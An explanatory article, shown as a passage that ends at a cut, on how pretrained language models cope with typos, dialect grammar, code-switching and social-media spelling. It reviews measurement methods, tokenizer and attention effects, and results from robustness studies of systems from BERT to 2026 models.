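# How well pretrained language models handle dialect, typos and naturally noisy text

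## What are dialect, noise and robustness in text, and how are they measured?

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each continuation of a text is, given the words so far. Chatbots, translation systems and many text classifiers use such models. Developers train and test them mostly on edited prose in a standard language, but users make typos, write in the grammar of their region or community, use the spelling of group chats, or mix two languages. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when the input differs from the text used to train it or usually used to test it. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results can disagree because the methods compare different things.

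### Four kinds of variation

The sentence "She usually works on Saturdays, so don't call her" is in edited English. The versions below, made up for illustration, carry the same message.

| Kind of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Accidental typo | She usualyl works on Saturdays, so don't call her. |
| Deliberate social-media spelling | she usually works saturdays sooo dont call her lol |
| Dialect grammar and vocabulary | She be working Saturdays, so don't call her. |
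| Code-switching | She usually works on Saturdays, así que no la llames. |

A typo is an error that the writer would fix on noticing it. The other versions follow conventions. Readers of group chats know that "sooo" adds emphasis. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, "be working" marks a habit, so it would be a mistake for a speaker to use it for what she is doing right now. Dialects also differ in vocabulary, so a Scottish writer might use "dinnae" for "don't". Code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, also follows patterns. Here the writer switches languages between clauses, and each clause is grammatical in its own language.

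These categories are less distinct than they look in the table. "Dont" may be a slip or a choice, and a reader can't tell which from the string alone. Noise here includes errors and irregular spellings but not dialect grammar, which is not an error. Benchmarks classify these variations differently. In *TokSuite*, a set of about 5,000 test questions in five languages, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) put typos under noise, repeated letters under register and style, and both dialects and code-switching under linguistic variety. Real messages also mix these categories. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that second-language English with typos lowered scores more than either did alone, so testing one kind at a time may understate the loss in performance that some users experience.

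### Training and distribution shift

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection chosen for a particular task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. In prompting, the user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark known as HELM, traces the current dominance of pretraining to ELMo, GPT and BERT, three models from 2018 and 2019.

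A model's training stages affect the possible causes of a drop in score on a robustness test. In the BERT years, researchers usually fine-tuned a model on a task's training set, then scored it on the original test items and on altered copies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) follows this procedure. A lower score on the altered copies could come from the pretraining text, the fine-tuning text, or both. A prompted model needs no fine-tuning for the particular task, though chatbot developers have usually done a good deal of fine-tuning before release.

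Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a classifier fine-tuned on newspaper articles is applied to tweets. The shift is harder to identify for a model pretrained on much of the web, which contains plenty of typos and dialect, because the difference may lie only in their proportions. Outsiders often cannot check this. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* left robustness to distribution shift out of its main measurements partly because measuring it requires information about the models' training data. Most tests compare results on altered text with results on ordinary test text, without establishing what was in the training data.

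### How a tokenizer cuts up a misspelled word

A subword tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives each piece's ID number instead of its letters. One common method, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary by starting from very small units and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore become single pieces, while rare strings stay split into several. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web pages where the typo "teh" is common is more likely to keep it as one piece than a tokenizer trained on edited text.

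Most misspellings are rare strings. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o keeps "doctor" whole but cuts "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", so the piece that appeared in thousands of training sentences about doctors is missing from the input. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that splits into more pieces. "Development" is a single piece, but it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment" without its p, and "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment" with an extra f in the middle.

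Models repair part of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues looked inside Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and checked whether its internal representation of a word's last fragment came to match that of the whole, correctly spelled word. When they cut a familiar word into fragments without changing any letter, the match appeared in at least one layer for 93.2% of words. When a typo caused the cut, the figure was 66%. Extra pieces alone therefore seem to cost rather little, and the altered letters cost more. (The test concerns internal representations; a model might still answer correctly from context when this match never appears.)

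A typo can also cause errors without splitting a word into more tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly, although each spelling is a single token. Dialect grammar often doesn't split words either. Every word in "She be working Saturdays" is common, and only the sequence is unusual in standard prose. If a model handles such a sentence badly, the more likely cause is what it learned about word sequences, and a better tokenizer would not obviously help.

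### Absolute and relative drops

A performance drop is the score on the original items minus the score on altered versions of the same items. Researchers report it in two forms:

absolute drop = original score − altered score

relative drop = (original score − altered score) / original score

If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the absolute drop is 9 percentage points and the relative drop is 10%. A weaker model that falls from 60% to 51% also loses 9 points, but its relative drop is 15%. Neither figure accounts for guessing. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so only 65 of the first model's 90 points are above chance, and it has lost about 14% of those. The same drop looks larger when measured in errors, because the error rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%.

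A drop in accuracy means little without the original score. In *TokSuite*, the model with the smallest average relative drop, 17% against a mean of 24%, used a tokenizer called TokenMonster, but it also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76% against a mean of 84%. Earlier research on images had the same problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, added fog, blur and other corruptions to photographs and tested several generations of image classifier. The newer networks made far fewer errors on the corrupted pictures than AlexNet, the oldest of them. But they had also improved on clean pictures, and measured by how much corruption added to their errors, they were if anything slightly worse. Someone choosing a system should look first at the score on altered text, since the drop measures only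 how much the alteration reduced accuracy.

A drop in accuracy is also a net figure, so a nine-point drop on 100 items could mean nine correct answers lost, or fifteen lost and six gained. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how often a small change to the input changed the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. Small test sets also make drops less precise. The general-knowledge part of *TokSuite* is built from 40 basic questions, so one question moves the original score by 2.5 points, and some of the reported drops are negative, meaning the score rose.

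The dialect gap is the difference between a model's scores on text in one dialect and text in another. It is a looser measure than a drop because the items in the two dialects don't have to correspond.

### Bits per byte

Accuracy needs questions with known answers, which few dialect corpora have. Bits per byte needs only text. It measures how poorly a model predicts a passage, adjusted for length. The definition, as *Objective vs. Search* (2026) and others give it, is

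bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

where P(text) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole passage. A byte is a unit of storage: in the usual encoding an unaccented English letter takes one, "é" takes two and most emoji take at least four. Lower values are better.

In an invented example, a model gives "the" a probability of 1/8 and then " doctor" 1/128. These count as 3 bits and 7 bits, and the phrase has 10 bytes, so the result is 1 bit per byte. If the text is instead "the doctro", split into three pieces with probabilities of 1/8, 1/4096 and 1/32, the total is 3 + 12 + 5 = 20 bits over the same 10 bytes, or 2 bits per byte. A compression program that used the model's predictions could store the text in about that total number of bits. Plain storage takes 8 bits per byte, and the compact nine-layer baseline model in the contest described by *Parameter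 Golf* (2026) reached 1.2244 bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed that this measure does not allow fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, although many papers prefer it for that purpose. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gave this as its reason for using the measure on tweets and on regional varieties of English. The number of bytes depends only on the text, but the number of bits also depends on the tokenizer. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over all V pieces in its vocabulary, so it needs log₂ V bits for each piece. A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per piece and lowers the number of pieces, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, untrained models with about 24,000 pieces scored best.

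A better bits-per-byte value also doesn't guarantee better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained 85 versions of one network on the same documents, each with a different tokenizer, and correlated bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on mathematics problems; on a grammar test it was +0.02. They varied the tokenizer, not the dialect, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to be careful. A higher value on AAE tweets shows that a model predicts those tweets less well, but it takes a separate test to find out whether the model also answers questions in AAE less well.

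Comparing one model on two texts avoids the problem of different tokenizers, but the result still depends on spelling length. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, give the example of the Czech word "puč" and its German equivalent "Putsch". If a model finds both equally probable, the German word gets a better score in bits per character because the same number of bits is divided by more letters. Social-media spelling has the same effect. If "tomorrow" and "tmrw" each have a probability of 1/256, the full spelling takes 1 bit per byte and the short one takes 2. Cotterell and colleagues corrected for length by using translations of the same sentences and dividing each total by the length of the English version. French looked easier to predict than English under the ordinary measure, but under the corrected one English was the easiest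 of their 21 languages for the neural model they tested.

### Matched and unmatched comparisons

That remedy requires the same content in every version. A matched comparison uses a parallel test set, which holds the same items in two or more varieties so that only the wording differs. An unmatched comparison uses different texts from each group. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* includes both. For some tasks, it substituted AAE forms into existing test items. For prediction, it sampled 50,000 tweets from users in each of two groups, which an earlier project had separated by estimating demographics from the users' locations.

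The advantage of unmatched text is that people wrote it for their own reasons, but the groups may also differ in what they write about. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) notes that a model's success at prediction reflects topic, meaning, style and density of information as well as the language. If one sample of tweets has more proper names or song lyrics than the other, the model's scores will differ for reasons unrelated to dialect. Such a comparison can show that a model performs worse on one body of text, but not how much of the difference comes from grammar or spelling.

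A matched set can show that if the second version is good, but each way of producing that version can introduce problems. Cotterell and colleagues note that translators tend to simplify. A program that swaps in dialect forms may produce sentences that no speaker would write. Even a perfect rewriting keeps the topics of the people who wrote the originals, a limit that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* acknowledges for its own altered items. One way to avoid this last problem is to start from dialect text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) started with 17,479 natural AAE tweets and paired each with a standard version, so the standard text is the artificial one. Three native speakers found that the meanings matched 91.3% of the time, which is high, but changes in meaning could still account for some of a measured gap.

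De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) observe in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* that most evaluations of bias against AAE and other varieties have used synthetic, stylized or decontextualized text. Their test uses 100 short excerpts of recorded conversation.

### Natural and synthetic noise

Studying errors involves a similar trade-off. Synthetic noise comes from a program that swaps, drops or inserts letters. It is easy to produce and works on any existing test, and each noisy text can be compared with its clean original. The experimenter can also control the amount of noise and increase it step by step. However, it is difficult to make the errors realistic. Trying to make typos more realistic, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) models them on typing patterns and the keyboard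 layouts of different languages, and uses human judges to check the result.

Natural noise is what people produce while writing, and it can look quite different from artificial noise. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) includes a small hand analysis of about 40 German errors. About 34% were spellings based on sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. The program that made the study's synthetic errors did not directly produce either type, and no translation model trained only on its output did well on the natural errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reached the opposite result with a balanced mixture of four error types, each applied to 10% of the words. The two findings are compatible if the result depends on how the artificial errors are made. Artificial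 errors can stand in for real ones when they are similar enough, but only a test on natural errors can show whether they are.

Natural errors also have drawbacks. Measuring how much they lower performance requires a clean version of the text, and a corrector sometimes has to guess what the writer meant. The 2019 translation study took real misspellings from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history and from corrected essays, then inserted them into clean sentences, so their placement was artificial. Many words had no recorded misspelling, so even at the highest setting only 20–50% of words changed, depending on the language. If researchers instead compare messages that happen to contain errors with messages that do not, the two sets are again unmatched, since hurried writers and language learners may also write about different things.

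### Average-case and worst-case noise

The last choice is which errors to count. Average-case noise is drawn at random or from real use. Worst-case noise is chosen because it makes the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the average case as

E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f is the model, and c is a corruption drawn according to how often it occurs in the world. The formula gives the expected accuracy on corrupted inputs. The worst-case version replaces the expectation E with a minimum over all small changes, and an opponent who knows the model may pick the change.

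The difference between random and targeted typos can be large. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested BERT on classifying sentences as positive or negative. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text, 86.1% with one typo in a random place, and 69.0% with one typo in the word that most affected the model's output. With ten typos, however, accuracy fell to 39.3% for random typos and only 53.0% for targeted ones. The worst possible typos must lower accuracy at least as much as random ones, so the targeted method had not found them. An attack therefore shows only that accuracy can fall at least as far as measured, and it may be able to fall further.

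Robustness can also be measured as a guaranteed minimum accuracy. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) mapped sentences to a smaller set of codes before the model processed them, which made it possible to bound the effect of every typo in a defined family. Across six language tasks, the system was guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 71.3% against any typos from that family. An earlier defence, which corrected the spelling first, fell to 35.3% under one simple attack. The guarantee does not cover misspellings outside the defined family.

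*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* measures robustness by applying a fixed set of mild changes, such as common misspellings, to each test item and keeping the model's worst result for that item. Readers easily mistake this score for an average. Suppose a model scores 90% on each of three altered versions of a 100-item test. Its robustness score is 90% if it fails the same ten items every time, but 70% if it fails a different ten each time. The score can therefore be lower than the average even though the changes aren't tailored to the model, and it isn't comparable to a mean drop from another study.

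Worst-case results matter when someone has a motive to make the model fail, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. They are of little use for predicting how the model will perform for an ordinary user typing on a small keyboard. Average-case results can predict that, but only if the errors in the test are about as frequent as the errors people make and include about the same mix of types. For example, a test with a typo in every fifth word overstates the performance loss for anyone who makes fewer typos.

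## How much do typos harm language models, and why?

Typos have lowered accuracy in most tests since 2017, but by very different amounts. In 2026 tests on English questions, errors in about one word in ten barely affected some models' accuracy but lowered others' by about 17 percentage points. The loss depends on how the error changes the word and whether the rest of the text makes the intended word clear. Some of the largest drops come from tests in which the typos changed numbers in the questions.

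### Translation systems before pretraining

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, by Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk, tested three systems trained only on sentences paired with their translations, without pretraining. The systems translated French, German and Czech TED talks into English. Two, char2char and charCNN, worked from individual characters, and the third, Nematus, worked from subword pieces.

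Belinkov and Bisk collected natural errors from records of corrections. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history and were mostly wrong accents, homophones and verb forms. The German errors came from Wikipedia revisions and the writing of language learners, and the Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers. They replaced each word in the talks that had a recorded error with that error, which changed between 40% and 51% of the test words. They also used four kinds of synthetic noise. The table gives results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one.

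| Noise | "noise" becomes | French, charCNN | Czech, Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | noise | 42.5 | 29.7 |
| Swap: two neighbouring letters change places | nosie | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| Mid: all letters except the first and last in random order | nisoe | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Rand: all letters in random order | iones | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Key: one letter becomes its neighbour on the keyboard | noide | 8.3 | 1.4 |
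| Natural errors | (varies) | 17.4 | 11.9 |

Natural errors look milder in the table, but they changed only about half the words. The synthetic noise changed every word, or every word of at least four letters for Swap and Mid, so the table can't show which kind does more damage per error. One wrong letter per word was enough to make the subword system's output nearly worthless. Google Translate, a finished product, also fell from 43.3 to 16.7 on the French text with natural errors.

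In the next experiment, training on noisy text helped mainly with similar noise. A French charCNN model trained on keyboard typos scored 38.9 on keyboard typos but only 10.6 on swaps. On natural errors it scored 16.9, slightly below the model trained on clean text. A model trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.5 on swaps, a milder form of scrambling, but 3.1 on keyboard typos. Training on natural errors raised the score on such errors to 36.0 but lowered the score on clean text to 28.8. A model trained on a mixture of scrambling, keyboard typos and natural errors scored between 31.8 and 37.0 on every test, including the clean one.

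So the models had learned to handle particular kinds of errors but had gained little general tolerance of misspelling. Training on the balanced error mixture in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* generalized better, but it too recovered only part of the loss caused by natural errors, ranging from 20% in Czech to 50% in German.

### BERT and its contemporaries

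Pretraining exposed models to far more text, presumably including many typos, yet the first tests on BERT still found large drops in performance. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, who wrote *Noisy Text Data* (2020), were building a system to screen job candidates over WhatsApp, and many of its users made spelling mistakes on small phone keypads. To simulate these mistakes, they replaced random characters in three standard datasets with characters from neighbouring keys. Two of the datasets, IMDB and SST-2, contain film reviews to classify as positive or negative. BERT is scored on them by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. On the third, STS-B, BERT rates how similar two sentences are, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and human ones.

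| Characters replaced | IMDB | SST-2 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 22.5% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

These rates are per character, so the share of words with errors is higher. If each character has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error. At 10% the chance is 41%, well beyond ordinary careless typing. Kumar and colleagues also added the noise before splitting the data into training and test sets, so their BERT learned the task from noisy examples. This may have helped it cope with typos or made it learn the task less well, and the drop combines both effects.

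*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, by Milad Moradi and Matthias Samwald, avoids this problem because it changed only the test items. It tested BERT, two of its successors (RoBERTa and XLNet), and the older ELMo on five tasks: classifying questions, judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding names in news stories, rating the similarity of sentences, and answering questions. A single character-level edit per item lowered the average score by 8 to 18 points, depending on the model and task. Four edits lowered it by 12 to 22 points, so most of the loss came with the first edit.

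ELMo builds its representation of each word from characters, and it lost less accuracy than the other models on several tasks. On question classification, it dropped 8.8 points, while BERT dropped 15.8. With one letter inserted, ELMo scored 80.4 and BERT 77.4, although BERT was well ahead on clean text. This is some evidence that splitting words into subwords causes part of the loss, but the two models also differ in size, architecture and training.

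The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Moradi and Samwald found that swapping two letters cut BERT's sentiment accuracy from 92.2% to 78.3%, whereas *Adv-BERT* found a drop of only about 7 points for one random typo on the same kind of task. Moradi and Samwald's largest drops, down to 62.0% for BERT on sentiment, came from misspellings in Wikipedia's list of common ones. This is surprising because common misspellings are the most likely to appear in pretraining text.

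### Reasoning problems

A model that generates an answer in several steps has more opportunities to go wrong. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for the typos that did the most harm to such answers. They fixed a target sentence T, an apology for being unable to answer, and looked for an altered question Q′ that made it as likely as possible. In symbols, they minimized

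L(Q′) = −log P(T | Q′)

The search first finds the words in the question that most affect L. It then makes a batch of copies of the question, each with one random typo in one of those words: a letter swapped for one on a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. It keeps the copy with the lowest L and repeats the process until it has made the chosen number of edits.

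On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, one typo chosen to mislead the model lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. Random typos did much less harm. Across GSM8K and two broader tests of reasoning and knowledge, four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 2.6 points on average, while four chosen ones lowered it by 11.9. For the larger Vicuna-33B, the drops were 0.6 and 9.7 points. The chosen typos are therefore a poor guide to the loss for an ordinary user, but they do show which words matter. Nearly half of them fell on nouns, and in the mathematics problems they often fell on words such as "many", "each" and "total".

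Eight typo edits per question lowered GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 100 GSM8K questions from 88% to 81%. Gan and colleagues took the small drop as a sign of comprehension similar to a human's. However, they had chosen the typos to mislead Mistral-7B, and typos chosen to mislead GPT-4 might have lowered its accuracy more.

The broadest test of ordinary typing errors is *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, by Raoyuan Zhao, Yihong Liu and colleagues. Their typo generator, MulTypo, alters longer words more often, puts most errors towards the middle or end of a word, and swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 for sentences with typos not based on the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18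 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages, without adding typos to numbers.

Typos hurt performance more on some tasks than others. With errors in 10% of words, the Qwen models' scores barely changed on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50 to about 45 on reading comprehension. On school mathematics, their scores fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 with errors in 70% of words. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them less sensitive to typos, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

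The harm also varied by language. At the 10% rate, averaged over tasks, the three families' results ranged from a slight gain to a 5.6% relative drop in English, compared with drops of 5.9% to 17.5% in Bengali and 4.7% to 15.8% in Russian. MulTypo doesn't cover Korean, in which several letters form one syllable block. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), errors inside these blocks lowered the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did. English results are therefore a poor guide to other languages and may well understate the harm.

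Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo's typos with real corrections from Wikipedia, using one Gemma model and four languages. At a 10% rate, the two had nearly the same effect on mathematics, with scores of 53.8 and 53.3. At 70%, however, the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's typos and 16.4 with the Wikipedia edits. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which makes them harsher than typos.

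### Tests on 2026 models

Two studies from August 2026 tested newer models, with conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one error into each of 10% of the words in GSM8K and three sets of questions on reading and common sense. GPT-5.4's average score across the four sets fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key errors and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With its thinking mode on, which makes the model work through intermediate steps before answering, the score fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 86.9% to 73.2% and 70.2% respectively.

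Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found nearly the opposite for Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its score by 6.8 points without thinking and by 1.8 points with it. Replacing letters at random lowered the score by 7.3 points without thinking and had no measurable effect with it.

The studies used different models and benchmarks, and Hu and colleagues protected numbers from typos while Zhu and colleagues did not. If "48 apples" becomes "84 apples", a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong against the original answer key. This may explain part of the conflict, including the very different results for swapped letters on GSM8K, where Qwen3.5-9B lost about 28 points in one study and the five models in the other lost 1.9 on average. But altered numbers alone don't explain why Qwen3.5-9B also lost 17 points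 on questions about physical common sense, which seldom depend on numbers, or why GPT-5.4 did worse with thinking than without it. The evidence that thinking solves the problem is also thin, since it comes from one small model on one benchmark.

In a separate test with two models, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly flat until about 12% of words contained an error, then fell steeply. With an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 30 to 40 points. Someone who mistypes an occasional word is in the flat range. Small drops in that range are hard to measure, because 7.5% of answers changed between correct and incorrect when the same models answered the same clean questions twice.

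Averages hide large differences between models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models that sort users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%, but typos reduced its accuracy almost nine times as much as that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost only 1.3 points. Other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact order could change, but the losses vary so widely that accuracy on clean text is a poor basis for choosing a model that will receive messy text. In a small test on legal questions, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also found that losses differed across three models, possibly by enough to change their ranking.

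The harm from typos can also be hard to see when a model scores poorly on clean text, because it is already guessing at many questions and has few correct answers to lose. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell steadily as typos increased. But on the harder MMLU-Pro, two small Gemma models scored slightly higher with typos than without, and on the very difficult GPQA there was no clear pattern.

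### From a wrong letter to a wrong answer

The harm begins in the tokenizer. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with what remains. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, "nature" is a single piece, but the typo "natuee" is split into "nat", "ue" and "e". Similarly, "rathee" for "rather" becomes "rat" and "hee". As with "doctro" earlier, the model no longer receives the familiar piece, and the pieces it receives instead have different associations.

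Kumar and colleagues blamed BERT's lower scores on this splitting but did not isolate its effect. When they tried two other ways of splitting the text, scores fell further, even on clean text, because BERT had no learned representation for most of the new pieces. Hu and colleagues later provided better evidence. They compared 18 kinds of change to questions, including simulated dictation, and measured how many of a question's original pieces remained after each. The change in accuracy correlated at 0.79 with the share of original pieces that remained, but only weakly, at −0.28, with the share of new pieces in the altered question. This fits the idea that losing the original word does more harm than making the text longer or stranger.

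The type of pieces a typo splits a word into seems to matter more than the number. Zhu and colleagues tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the errors that software makes when it reads scanned pages and confuses similar-looking characters. These errors split words into more pieces than swapped letters did, yet accuracy on GSM8K was 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters, compared with 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the scanning errors produced pieces the model had often seen before. The comparison used only 100 questions from two benchmarks combined, so it is suggestive at best.

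The next step is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of the text as it processes each piece. In one problem from Gan and colleagues, when "much" became "muxh", the model's attention moved away from "increased" and "by 150%" and towards "the house", and its reasoning then went wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured the same tendency across many questions and found that damaged pieces often attracted more than their share of attention.

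Much of the extra attention to unusual pieces may help the model repair the typo, and is not simply a cause of its errors. In further experiments, reducing this attention lowered accuracy on GSM8K by up to a further 31 points, apparently because the model had been using those pieces to work out the intended word. Using the attention pattern from the clean question but leaving the damaged pieces in place made three of four models do significantly worse. Restoring both the pieces and the attention recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models, with no significant recovery in the fourth.

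Context makes that repair possible. In "The doctro wrote a prescription", the letters suggest "doctor" and so does the rest of the sentence. An ideal reader would combine the two clues as follows:

P(word | typed letters, context) ∝ P(typed letters | word) × P(word | context)

The word behind a typo can be inferred from how likely someone who meant that word would be to type those letters, and how well the word fits the sentence. Language models don't explicitly calculate this, but they appear to do something with a similar effect. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, found units in several models that become active when the input contains typos. Units in the early and late layers helped to fix typos using nearby text, while units in the middle layers handled most of the repair that needed wider context.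 The same units also contributed to understanding ordinary text, so typo repair seems to be part of normal processing rather than a separate spelling checker.

The formula also shows why errors concentrated in a few words do more harm than errors spread across many. Hu and colleagues found that making three edits to each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one edit to each of 50%. A word is much harder to recognize from its spelling with three wrong letters than with one.

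If the model fails to repair a typo, later steps build on the mistake. Another problem from Gan and colleagues had "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has". The model reversed the relation between this year's and last year's novels, and everything it calculated after that was wrong. By contrast, a classifier that misreads one word of a long review can still use the other words.

### Numbers, names and negations

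Some errors can't be corrected from the typed characters or the surrounding sentence. If a price of 18 dollars is mistyped as 81 dollars, 81 is still a valid number, and the sentence usually makes sense with either price. Neither a model nor a person can recover the original unless the text repeats it or something else in the problem rules out the wrong value.

The harm a typo does depends heavily on whether it damages information that the answer needs. Zhu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K problems that the models had answered correctly before the letters were swapped. Swaps that hit a number made 77% of the answers wrong, compared with 33% for swaps that hit only other words. In a more controlled test, on problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points. Typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which is within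 the margin of error.

Typos in names and negations should be hard to repair, like typos in numbers, when they produce another valid word. This is an inference, because the studies above measured the effect for numbers and did not separate out names or negations. "Maria" can become "Mario", and most sentences would make sense with either. "The drug is not safe for children" becomes "The drug is now safe for children" with one changed letter, and both are good English. Background knowledge might favour one reading, but a model that corrected every surprising statement would also corrupt true ones. A typo that produces a non-word, such as "nto" for "not", is much easier to repair.

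Test designers have to decide whether to allow typos in numbers. Zhao and colleagues kept typos out of numbers, whether written as digits or words, so that their scores would reflect tolerance of typos and not altered problems. But people mistype numbers too, so such a test understates how often real errors lead to wrong answers. A test that allows typos in numbers includes those errors, but it counts some answers as failures of the model when the typo had changed the question.

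### What misspellings cost human readers

Belinkov and Bisk gave a German version of a scrambled message that circulated online in the early 2000s to a native speaker, who translated it without trouble, and to their three translation systems, which produced nonsense. The message claimed that people can read words easily as long as the first and last letters are in place, and credited the finding to research at Cambridge University. No such research existed, but a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge looked into the claim and found it partly true.

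Reading such text does take longer. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) tracked the eyes of 30 students as they read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had transposed letters. The students read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. They slowed by 11%, to 227, when the transpositions were inside words, as in "probelm". Transpositions at the end, as in "problme", reduced their speed to 189, and those at the beginning, as in "rpoblem", to 163. The students still answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, but half of them reported not understanding a few words.

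Wrong letters make text much harder for people to read than misplaced ones do. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced some of the originals, and tripled or quadrupled when the new letters looked different. Comprehension usually suffered as well. With an equal share of characters changed, the models tested by Hu and colleagues also lost more from replaced letters (23.8 points) than from transposed or doubled ones (2.4 points). By contrast, all four of the smaller models tested by Zhu and colleagues lost more on average from swapped letters than from replaced ones.

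Typos mainly slow people down. The students' eyes stopped more often and for longer on the altered sentences, and went back to earlier text more often when the beginnings of words were wrong. A model that answers immediately can't reread the question in this way. Thinking before answering is the closest equivalent, and it helped Qwen3-8B, as the comparison would suggest, but not GPT-5.4.

Direct comparisons of people's and models' accuracy tend to overstate how well people handle typos. Moradi and Samwald showed 20 participants texts with one to three alterations, mostly of single characters. On average, participants judged 94% of the altered texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. But they could see the original beside each altered text, and they did not have to perform the models' tasks.

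## How well do models handle social-media spelling and other user-written text?

Much of the irregular spelling on social media is deliberate and adds meaning. In a 2023 translation test on such text, GPT-4 lost little quality, while most other systems lost more than twice as much. Models have more trouble with tone, which they often flatten in translation, and test designers disagree about how much of it a translation should keep.

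### Why people write "u", "sooo" and "finna"

*What to do about bad language on the internet* (Eisenstein, 2013) reviewed research on why online writing differs from edited text. Language software of the time performed badly on online writing. A program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on was 97% accurate on the *Wall Street Journal* but 85% on Twitter. A program that finds names scored an F1 of 86% on a standard test set and 44% on tweets.

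The evidence Eisenstein collected is mostly against the then-common explanation that people on social media can't spell. For example, Michelle Drouin and Claire Davis found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who used non-standard vocabulary in text messages and people who didn't.

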